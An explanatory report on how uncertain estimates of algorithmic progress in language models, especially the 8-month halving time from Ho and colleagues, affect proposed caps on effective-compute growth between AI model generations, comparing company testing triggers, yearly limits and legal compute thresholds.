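# How uncertain estimates of algorithmic progress bear on caps on the growth of AI models between generations

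## Effective compute, halving times and what a cap would limit

Effective compute combines the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model with the efficiency of the developer's methods. Some proposals for governing AI would cap its growth, so that each new generation of models could have only a few times as much effective compute as the generation before. Researchers can count the arithmetic fairly well, but they know much less about the efficiency. The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, with an interval of about 2 to 22 months in one version of the paper. Whether a cap can work despite this uncertainty depends on what the estimates measure and how errors in them affect a comparison of two models.

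### Training compute and the algorithmic multiplier

A developer trains a language model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate the total. The first uses the number of chips, how fast they ran and for how long. The second uses the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, D. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably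 passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

A model's performance depends on more than this raw count, known as physical compute, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less arithmetic. They have replaced older network designs with the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, found better ratios of parameters to data, and filtered their training text more carefully. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a curve of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. Ho suspects that most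 of the gain may come from better data, which would make the usual term "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer.

The algorithmic multiplier, often called "compute-equivalent gain" in the literature, is the factor by which better algorithms or data cut the compute needed for a fixed performance. If an old method needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 10²⁵, the multiplier is 3. Effective compute is physical compute times this multiplier.

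Hernandez and Brown (2020) gave an early version of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained a series of image classifiers and found that the best method of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, to reach AlexNet's accuracy. From 2012 to 2018 the saving was 25-fold, while the physical compute used in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold. They multiplied the two to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. This is how much the 2012 methods would have had to be scaled up, with some tuning but no other new ideas, to match the systems of 2018. They labelled this part of their paper speculative, since nobody has run a 2012 method at anything like that scale.

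Multiplying training compute C by an algorithmic multiplier A assumes that a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), performance depends only on the product A·C, so a large run with old methods and a small run with new ones should perform equally well if their products are equal. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues drop this assumption and replace A with a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) to match the old method's performance at compute C. A gain is scale-dependent if its f(C) changes with C. When gains are scale-dependent, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another, so a figure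 for effective compute means little without a stated baseline.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also fits the definition badly. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to train the small model, but as Ho points out, it does not let a developer whose largest run was 10²⁵ FLOP build a more capable model with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

### From a halving time to a multiplier

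Researchers usually report algorithmic progress as a rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the 8-month figure, assume that efficiency grows exponentially. If the growth rate is g, the multiplier after a time t is e^(gt), and it reaches 2 when t = ln 2 / g. This time is the halving time T, since a doubled multiplier means half the compute for the same performance. Substituting T for g gives

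m = 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of halvings in the interval. With T = 8 months, a year contains 1.5 halvings, and 2 to the power 1.5 is about 2.8.

Ho and colleagues calculate T from two halving times, T_N for parameters and T_D for data, because methods can improve in how efficiently they use each. The growth rates of the two efficiencies add, so 1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. If each efficiency doubled every 16 months, the compute requirement would halve every 8 months.

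Other sources give a yearly factor, which converts to a halving time in months by T = 12 / log₂(factor). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses this conversion to compare the 8-month figure with two others. About 4× a year gives a halving time of 6 months, and about 3× a year gives 7½ months. At 10× a year, the halving time would be 3.6 months.

The table gives the multiplier for a halving time of 8 months, and for values half and twice as long.

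| Interval t | T = 4 months | T = 8 months | T = 16 months | Ratio of T = 4 to T = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 18 months | 22.6 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 10.4 |

### Steps and caps

A step is the ratio of a new model's effective compute to that of the model it is compared with. Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁶ FLOP and another six months later with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while its methods improve at the 8-month rate. Physical compute grows by a factor of 2 and the multiplier by a factor of 1.7, so the step is 2 × 1.7 = 3.4.

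A cap is the largest increase in effective compute that a rule permits from one generation to the next. Under a cap of 3, the developer in the example would be over the limit even though it only doubled its physical compute. To comply, it could use at most about 1.8 times its old physical compute (the cap of 3 divided by the multiplier of 1.7). If it waited 18 months instead, the multiplier alone would be 4.8, so even a run of the same size as the last one would break the cap. The developer would have to cut its physical compute to under two thirds of the earlier amount. A limit on physical compute differs mainly in that it doesn't restrict better algorithms and data at all.

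A cap on the size of each step does not by itself limit speed. Two steps of 3 make a ninefold increase, and the definition allows a developer to take both in the same year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites growth of about 4× a year in the compute of the largest training runs and about 6× a year in algorithmic efficiency. Together these would raise effective compute 24-fold a year, or nearly three steps of 3. A rule meant to slow progress therefore also has to regulate the time between generations.

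A step is a product, so an error in any of its factors multiplies the whole step. If the true multiplier in the earlier step of 3.4 is 1.5 times what the developer believes, the true step is about 5. The true step would still be 1.5 times the stated one if the developer had scaled up its physical compute tenfold instead of twofold, whereas an error of "plus or minus 0.5" would matter less for a larger step. Errors from different sources also multiply, so if the true physical compute is 1.2 times the reported figure as well, the total error is 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. Errors compound across steps too. A developer that understates four steps in a row by a factor of 1.5 ends up with about five times the effective compute it has recorded.

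An error in the halving time matters more, because T is in the exponent. The last column of the table gives the ratio between the multipliers for T = 4 and T = 16. For models released three months apart the ratio is 1.5, which a careful rule could allow for. Every further three months between releases multiplies it by about 1.5 again, so it reaches 10 for models released a year and a half apart.

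Overestimating T also distorts the multiplier more than underestimating it does. If T is 4 months instead of 8, twice as many halvings fit into a year and the multiplier rises from 2.8 to 8. If T is 16 months, the multiplier falls only to 1.7. The short end of the interval for T therefore matters most for a rule meant to prevent large steps.

### What a confidence interval covers

If researchers could repeat a study many times with fresh data of the same kind, 90% of the 90% confidence intervals they computed would contain the true value, provided that their statistical model is right. Researchers often compute such intervals with the bootstrap, in which they draw random samples from their own dataset, fit the statistical model to each sample and measure how much the estimates vary. Ho and colleagues did this 100 times to compute an interval for the contribution of the transformer. The variation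 shows how much the result depends on which AI models happened to be in the dataset.

An interval estimated from one statistical model does not reflect how the result would change under a different model. Ho and colleagues went further than many by fitting a range of alternative equations. In the published version, their preferred equation gives a halving time between 3.3 and 11.3 months, and pooling the alternatives widens this to between 1.7 and 22.5 months. Even the wider interval depends on assumptions that the equations share, including that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Looking back in 2026, Ho calls this assumption "clearly false". He reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that it could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

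The interval also does not account for changes after 2023, when the dataset ends. The dataset covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2023, developers have put much more effort into post-training, which includes the techniques behind reasoning models. A cap could also change the rate. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that growing compute budgets, more than the passage of time, have driven the measured efficiency gains. If they are right, a cap that slows the growth of physical compute would also slow algorithmic gains, and the historical rate would overstate progress under the cap.

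Some published ranges are credible intervals, to which a person assigns a given probability after weighing everything that might be wrong. Ho's best guess for all of training, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% credible interval from 2× to 50×, or halving times of roughly 2 to 12 months. He adds that he might give different numbers on another day. A credible interval is a franker statement of ignorance than a confidence interval, but nobody can check it by rerunning a calculation.

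### The historical rate and the single step

All of these intervals describe an average over the field, but a cap applies to two models from one developer. Knowing the historical rate exactly would not tell us how large a particular developer's next step will be, just as a survey can measure a population's average height to within a few millimetres even though the next person measured may be 20 centimetres taller. Ho and colleagues warn that their method cannot give reliable figures for short periods or for single innovations.

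Hernandez and Brown reported both quantities in one table. For image classification, where many groups contributed over several years, efficiency doubled every 16 months. For OpenAI's system that plays the video game Dota, a rerun two months later needed one fifth of the compute, equivalent to a doubling every 25 days. At a 16-month doubling time, efficiency would have risen by 9% over those two months. They noted that the Dota result came from one research group over a short time and belongs to a different regime.

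The more recent *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 to estimate how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, depends on its training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by the whole field raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of the study's three periods. The differences between models that remained after accounting for all three factors were much larger. Among models from the ten main developers, those at the 90th percentile turned compute into test scores 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

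The figure of 41 probably overstates the spread of steps between flagship models. The sample includes many small and specialised models, and the spread depends heavily on the choice of test, reaching 186 on a mathematics test. The compute figures for many large proprietary models are estimates by outsiders, and any error in them appears in this calculation as a difference in efficiency. But even a much smaller spread would make the field's average a poor predictor of a single step.

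The averages also differ in what they measure. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. The upper end matches *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That estimate measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the least compute any developer needs to reach a capability that others have already reached. Frontier progress is the gain in what the best models can do at a given amount of compute, and it is closer to what a cap between successive flagship models would restrict. A latecomer can learn from published work and distil from stronger models, so the compute needed to catch up can fall 60-fold in a year without the leading developer's multiplier growing 60-fold.

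A regulator who must choose a cap before the next model exists has little to go on except the historical rate of algorithmic progress. Once a developer has both its old and new training methods, it can train models with each and compare them directly. The calculation then no longer needs the halving time, and the only remaining error comes from that comparison.

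## Caps and step sizes that have been proposed or used

A cap of "a few times" per generation could mean a factor of 2, 4 or 10, and the choice greatly affects what a developer may build. The closest precedents are in the safety policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in 2023 and 2024. Each company named a multiple of effective compute at which it would test a model again for dangerous capabilities. These multiples triggered testing but did not limit how large the next model could be.

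### The testing triggers of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI chose the smallest multiple. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), it promised to test its models as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes a similar promise to test at every doubling during a training run.

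OpenAI did not define effective compute in the framework. It also listed breakthroughs separately, which is odd because a better algorithm already raises effective compute. Perhaps OpenAI expected to track mainly physical compute and wanted to cover sudden gains that this measure would leave out. Such gains can be as large as the trigger. As an example of its highest level of risk from autonomous models, OpenAI described a model that finds and validates a twofold improvement in compute efficiency without human help.

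Under version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to track this by measuring its own models' capabilities directly, for example through cross-entropy loss (how badly a model predicts text it has not seen), so it did not need an industry-wide halving time.

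Anthropic also promised tests every three months, regardless of any change in effective compute, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools around a model. Loss on a body of text mostly reflects pre-training, so a model could become much more useful to an attacker while its measured effective compute barely changed. A cap based on the same measurement would also miss those improvements.

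Google DeepMind used the largest multiple. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, it aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to design early-warning tests with a large enough safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds of evaluation.

### Anthropic's buffer

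Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6×, which includes the 4× interval between rounds of tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D. Anthropic wanted its tests to be sensitive enough to give a warning at D/6. In the worst case, one round of tests takes place just before the model reaches D/6 and gives no warning. The next round comes after another fourfold increase, at 4 × D/6, or about 0.67D, when the model is still below the danger point by a factor of 6/4 = 1.5.

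This factor of 1.5 was the margin for everything else that could go wrong. Anthropic wanted to continue training during the tests, which would use up part of the margin. The company also warned that a partly trained model may perform worse in tests than the finished model would, since some of its fine-tuning is still to come. Underestimating the growth in effective compute would use up part of the same margin. If the developer measured a fourfold increase and the true increase was more than sixfold, the model could go from showing no warning signs to being dangerous between two rounds of tests.

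A regulator could build a cap in the same way, by permitting a measured step of up to 4 to keep the true step below 6. The rule's margin for error, the ratio of the cap to the largest permitted measured step, would then be 1.5. Whether that is enough depends on how accurately developers can measure a step.

Unlike a cap, Anthropic's policy allowed scaling to continue if tests gave no warning. A developer following it could have scaled up 100-fold in a single training run, with tests at 4×, 16× and 64×. Anthropic had promised to pause if the tests gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level of risk were not ready. The company thought that higher levels of risk might require a larger buffer or more frequent tests, for example at every doubling.

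### What the companies use now

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. It kept the 4× trigger but extended the three-month interval to six, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It also dropped the 6× buffer. The science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed between a current model and a dangerous one, according to the changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish a 6× buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk to be minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

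Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. In the changelog, Anthropic describes the February 2026 version only as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no reason for removing the trigger.

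Anthropic still uses effective compute in a footnote to describe the pace of progress. The company wants to detect when AI systems have doubled the rate of progress in AI, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" for that year is ninefold. At double the rate, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). The figures are illustrative, but they show how much growth the company considers normal for a year.

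OpenAI removed its 2× trigger in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, along with any other new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not already covered by its safeguards. This includes smaller updates and distilled models if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. OpenAI tests a model during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The change log doesn't mention the old trigger, but OpenAI observes elsewhere in the document that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A trigger based on training compute would tend to miss these capabilities. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this version may soon be replaced.

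Google has also put more weight on capabilities. An outside summary, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, describes assessments that follow jumps in capability on automated benchmarks. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains, alongside its existing critical levels.

These changes are weaker evidence against caps than they may seem. Anthropic gave up the buffer because it could not predict how much more compute would make a model dangerous. It did not say it couldn't measure a fourfold increase, and it kept that trigger in the same revision. Enforcing a cap on step size requires only that measurement. But the uncertain link between compute and danger makes the cap hard to choose, because there is no firm basis for thinking that a fourfold step is safe and a sixfold one is not.

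### A yearly limit on effective compute

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, an online post written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, proposes a limit that rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit would grow by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, each year, doubling every 18 months and rising 100-fold in a decade. The post presents the figure as a shared goal, modelled on the 2°C target for global warming, and leaves open which policies would achieve it.

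The limit starts from the largest training runs of 2022, which the post puts at about 10²⁴ FLOP:

maximum in year y = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (y − 2022)) FLOP

This cap would be 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 and would not reach 10²⁶ FLOP until 2032. GPT-4, which used an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would not have been allowed until March 2029.

The post suggests measuring growth by an "effective training footprint". A model's footprint is the physical compute used to train it, including the compute used to train any earlier model it builds on. If a major algorithmic innovation cuts the compute needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses the innovation in training rises by the same factor. The footprint is the same as effective compute, except that it leaves out minor innovations.

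The target is much stricter if algorithmic gains count towards it. With a halving time of 8 months, the multiplier grows 2.8-fold a year while the limit grows only 1.6-fold, so developers would have to cut the physical compute of their largest runs by about 44% every year. By 2026 the multiplier since 2022 would be 64, which would leave about 10²³ FLOP for the largest run, a tenth of the post's figure for 2022. Physical compute could stay level only if the halving time were at least 18 months. The post compares the target with growth of 0.5 OOMs a year in physical compute and does not work out the cuts that counting algorithmic gains would require. Counting only major innovations would loosen the limit, but by how much would depend heavily on which innovations count as major.

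In the discussion below the post, one reader worried about a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power that would let someone who broke the rule immediately build a far stronger model. Another doubted that other developers would accept a ceiling below GPT-4, which OpenAI had already built. The reply was that fixing the starting date in the past removes the incentive to delay negotiations in the hope of a higher limit. One reader also suggested limiting physical compute directly and adjusting the limit according to scores on a basket of benchmarks, much as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods.

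A yearly ceiling and a cap on step size also restrict different developers. Under the ceiling, a newcomer could go from a small model to the largest one allowed in a single step of perhaps 100-fold, while the leading developer would have to wait for the limit to rise. Under a cap of 4-fold per step, the newcomer would need at least four steps to grow 100-fold, but the leader could take as many steps in a year as it could manage.

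More recent calls to slow AI development have been less specific. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. The proposals ANI reported did not include a numerical limit on effective compute.

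### Fixed thresholds in physical compute

Legislators have so far used physical compute instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers may train models above these thresholds, but doing so brings extra duties. Companies can handle these duties separately from their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU law and states that the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

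A fixed threshold needs no algorithmic multiplier and no older method for comparison, but the capability of a model trained at the threshold rises as methods improve. With a halving time of 8 months, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, so a model with the same capability could fall below the American threshold. A fixed threshold also doesn't limit the size of steps above it, so a developer that has already passed 10²⁶ FLOP could make its next model 100 times larger without crossing another threshold.

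### Caps of 2, 4 and 10

The published figures suggest examining caps from 2 to 10. A cap of 2 matches OpenAI's trigger, and a cap of 4 matches Anthropic's. A cap of 10 is looser than any of the companies' triggers and close to the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example.

The table shows how long a developer would take to reach each cap if effective compute grew 9× a year, Anthropic's illustrative rate, or 24× a year, the rate implied by the estimates in *From AGI to ASI*. The last two columns show how much physical compute could grow under each cap between models released 6 or 12 months apart, if the halving time is 8 months.

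| Cap | Time to reach it at 9× a year | Time to reach it at 24× a year | Physical growth allowed over 6 months | Physical growth allowed over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 months | 2.6 months | 1.2× | 0.7× |
| 4 | 7.6 months | 5.2 months | 2.4× | 1.4× |
| 10 | 12.6 months | 8.7 months | 5.9× | 3.5× |

A cap binds more tightly when a developer releases new generations less often. At an 8-month halving time, the fivefold yearly growth in the physical compute of the largest models raises effective compute about 14-fold a year, which is more than any of the three caps allows in one step. Over six months, the increase is about 3.8-fold. A developer on a six-month cycle would therefore exceed a cap of 2, stay just within a cap of 4 and stay well within a cap of 10.

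## Estimates from the published record of language models

The 8-month halving time in these calculations comes from a statistical study of published results. Papers about language models often report how many parameters a model has, how much text its developers trained it on and how well it predicts a standard test text. Ho and colleagues gathered these figures for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that separates the effect of scale from the effect of the publication date. They counted any improvement that came with later dates, and not with more parameters or data, as algorithmic progress. This let them cover more than a decade without retraining old models. But they had only the combinations of scale and technique that developers happened to choose, which limits the estimate's precision.

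### The data and the scaling law

The dataset contains over 400 models from about 200 papers, including 25 models that Ho and colleagues tested themselves. About 231 had all the required information: a test result, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size. For the main analysis, the researchers kept at most three models from any one paper, since models from the same paper tend to share methods and add little independent evidence.

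The test texts are WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both taken from Wikipedia, and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the model's average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which relates loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

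L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. The second term shrinks as parameters increase, and the third shrinks as data increases. To include algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If two models have the same N and D, the later one should therefore have the lower loss. They set E to zero in most of their fits because they couldn't estimate it well from their data.

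### From coefficients to a halving time

The growth rates g_N and g_D do not come directly out of the fit. Ho and colleagues estimated the exponents α and β along with two yearly coefficients, here called a and b, for how fast the parameter term and the data term shrink over time if N and D stay fixed. They then divided:

g_N = a/α

g_D = b/β

T = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

The exponent β describes how fast the data term shrinks as the dataset grows, and b describes how fast it shrinks as time passes. Dividing b by β therefore gives the growth in the dataset that would have helped as much as one year of better methods.

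In the March 2024 preprint, the coefficients are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. Therefore g_N is about 0.06 a year and g_D is 0.90 a year, so T is 0.693/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The preprint's headline figure, 8.4 months, is slightly lower because it is the median over many bootstrap samples.

Because β is so small, a modest error in it changes the estimated halving time considerably. Its 95% interval runs from 0.023 to 0.062. With the other three coefficients fixed, the low end gives a halving time of about 5 months and the high end about 13 months. That range is nearly as wide as the preprint's full interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months.

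The division of progress between parameters and data is even less certain. The 95% interval for a runs from −0.058 to 0.032 and the interval for b from −0.002 to 0.080, so neither coefficient differs significantly from zero. But a tends to be low in bootstrap samples where b is high, so the two errors partly cancel, and Ho and colleagues could estimate the total rate more reliably than either part.

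### Ninety specifications

Many other equations could describe the same data. Ho and colleagues compared 15 structures. In some, the constants or rates differed between the three test texts. Others allowed progress only in parameters or only in data, gave transformers their own exponents, or let the exponents change over time. They tried each structure with six strengths of regularization, a penalty that keeps coefficients small, which made 90 specifications. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting each one to every language model except one, predicting the loss of the model left out, and repeating this for each model in turn.

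In the preprint, the preferred equation had a mean squared error of 0.0486. Another equation did slightly better, at 0.0485, but it had two more parameters and gave a separate rate of progress for each test text. At their best settings, 14 of the 15 structures had errors between 0.0485 and 0.054. Even an equation with no algorithmic progress reached 0.063. Cross-validation is therefore good evidence for including some progress but only weak evidence for choosing among the structures that include it, and these can imply quite different halving times.

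The remaining structure represented progress only as a change in the exponents α and β, and it predicted about as badly as a structure with no progress. Ho and colleagues concluded that this kind of progress had been negligible. Changing exponents are one way a gain could depend on scale, so their result is some evidence against large scale-dependent gains, at least at the scales they studied.

They also tried replacing N and D with total training compute. The error rose to 0.72, and the implied halving time fell to between 1 and 5 months. They rejected this equation because it ignores how compute is split between parameters and data, so it predicts the same performance for a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens as for a model with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens.

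### The preprint and the published version

Ho and colleagues presented a revised version at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024. The table compares the two versions, with halving times in months.

| Estimate | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Preferred equation, 90% interval | not given | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Preferred equation, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
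| Pooled equations, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Pooled equations, 90% interval | not given | 1.7 to 22.5 |
| Pooled equations, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |
| Abstract | 8 (5 to 14) | 8 (2 to 22) |

The main text of the NeurIPS version calls the range from 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, but the abstract and an appendix call it a 90% interval. The 90% label is probably right, because a footnote gives a wider range, 0.9 to 24.6 months, alongside the preprint's 95% intervals.

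The interval in the abstract widened mostly because Ho and colleagues chose to report a different one. The preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months covers only the uncertainty within the preferred equation, while the later interval of 2 to 22 months also covers uncertainty about which equation to use. The preprint already gave a pooled interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months in its main text, but not in its abstract.

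Ho and colleagues also changed which equations they pooled. In the preprint they took the ten specifications with the lowest prediction errors, but these covered only five of the 15 candidate structures, because several differed only in the strength of regularization. In the revision they used each structure once, at its best setting, to better represent the uncertainty over structures. This gives more weight to equations that predict somewhat worse, which may make the interval too wide.

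Some of the widening comes from data corrections that Ho and colleagues made before the revision, rather than from the choice of equation. The upper end of the preferred equation's 95% interval had been about three times the lower end, and it is now about six times. As they note, the resulting changes are well within the uncertainty they had already reported. But the corrections shortened the median by more than two months, which is a noticeable shift for a figure that people often quote without its interval.

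The ends of the intervals are also imprecise. With 100 bootstrap samples, each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme results at that end. For the same equation and data, the NeurIPS version gives the lower end as 2.4 months in one appendix and 2.6 in another. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the shortest halving times. With a halving time of 1.7 months, efficiency would improve more than 130-fold in a year.

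### Why the published record cannot narrow the range

Developers adopted better methods and larger training runs over the same years, so researchers have few comparisons that could separate their effects. Ho and colleagues give this correlation as one reason for their wide intervals. The correlation also makes the result depend heavily on estimating the effect of scale correctly, since algorithmic progress is the improvement left after subtracting that effect.

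Economists face a similar problem with total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this comparison. It argues that the usual equation, in which capability is compute C times an algorithmic factor A, is wrong because past gains have favoured large scales. As an extreme alternative, it considers capability equal to C × min(A, C), so that better algorithms help only if developers have enough compute to use them. While C is below A, capability is C². A researcher who divided capability by compute would get C and conclude that algorithms were improving as fast as compute was growing. This apparent progress would stop if developers stopped scaling up.

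Most of the language models in the dataset are small by current standards. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The largest recent training runs used over 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 10,000 times as much as nearly all of these models. Ho and colleagues warn that some innovations may stop helping at larger scales, while others may help only at those scales. Their estimated rate of progress implies a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but they never observed a gain that large.

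Papers also differ in how they test their models. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered it by about 30% in one older network. In a small reimplementation of GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, equal to almost four years of progress at that rate. Some of that gain probably reflects training text that resembles the test. Ho and colleagues argue that testing practices are unlikely to have improved enough on average to explain a 10% fall every year. This seems fair because a one-off fall of 30% spread over the 11 years of data comes to only about 3% a year. Such changes could still bias the estimated rate somewhat, and they add noise throughout the data.

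The definition of training data matters more. Ho and colleagues counted each token in a dataset once, even if the developer trained on it several times. When they counted every repetition, the median halving time in the NeurIPS version fell from 6.1 to 3.0 months. Many papers do not report the number of repetitions. When Ho and colleagues assumed a single pass in those cases, the median was 1.7 months, with a 95% interval from −7.3 to 20.2 months. The interval includes negative halving times, which would mean that compute requirements rose over time, so this version of the analysis shows no significant progress. Ho and colleagues distrust it because some developers repeat their data 100 to 1,000 times and later passes are worth much less than the first. When they discounted repetitions and kept the single-pass assumption, the median was 5.8 months.

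Other checks changed the result less. In the NeurIPS version, the median was 5.4 months with the irreducible loss E included, 5.5 months with an allowance for vocabulary size, and 4.5 months with all models from each paper included and corrected for similarity.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate by splitting the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The rate differed clearly before and after 2017 but only slightly at the other dates, and they had too little data to rule out moderate changes.

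Ho and colleagues also estimated the effect of a single innovation, the transformer, with a wide range. They found that it reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. That would equal nearly two years of average progress, so a developer that adopted something comparable between two generations would advance much more than the average rate suggests. In the preprint, when they analysed only models without transformers, the 95% interval for the halving time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months.

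They also calculated the gain from the Chinchilla law, a better rule for balancing parameters and data. At the scale of Google's 2022 PaLM model, the gain was a factor of 4 in the preprint and 1.6 in the NeurIPS version.

### The earlier estimate for image classifiers

The method came from computer vision. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a similar equation to the accuracy of image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 9 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 months.

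The similarity to the 8-month figure for language models is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the two research teams overlapped and both assumed a constant exponential rate that applies to every developer. Erdil and Besiroglu caution that their data could not show whether the rate had been constant, because they had too few models from the early years to estimate each year separately.

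They also showed how much the halving time depends on the level of performance a researcher chooses. It was 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, 6.7 months for 80% and 5.4 months for 84%. For 88%, close to the best result at the time, it was only 0.67 months.

An early method can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so better algorithms appear to save little. For a target near the limit of current methods, an early method might need an enormous amount of compute or might never succeed, so nearly all the improvement appears to come from algorithms. Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, a fairly easy target by 2020. Erdil and Besiroglu give this as one reason why Hernandez and Brown found a slower halving time of 16 months.

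The same problem appears with language models. As a check on their main method, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. In the preprint, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM's performance halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. They did not rely on this comparison, partly because few models were suitable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports a very wide range of estimates from such comparisons.

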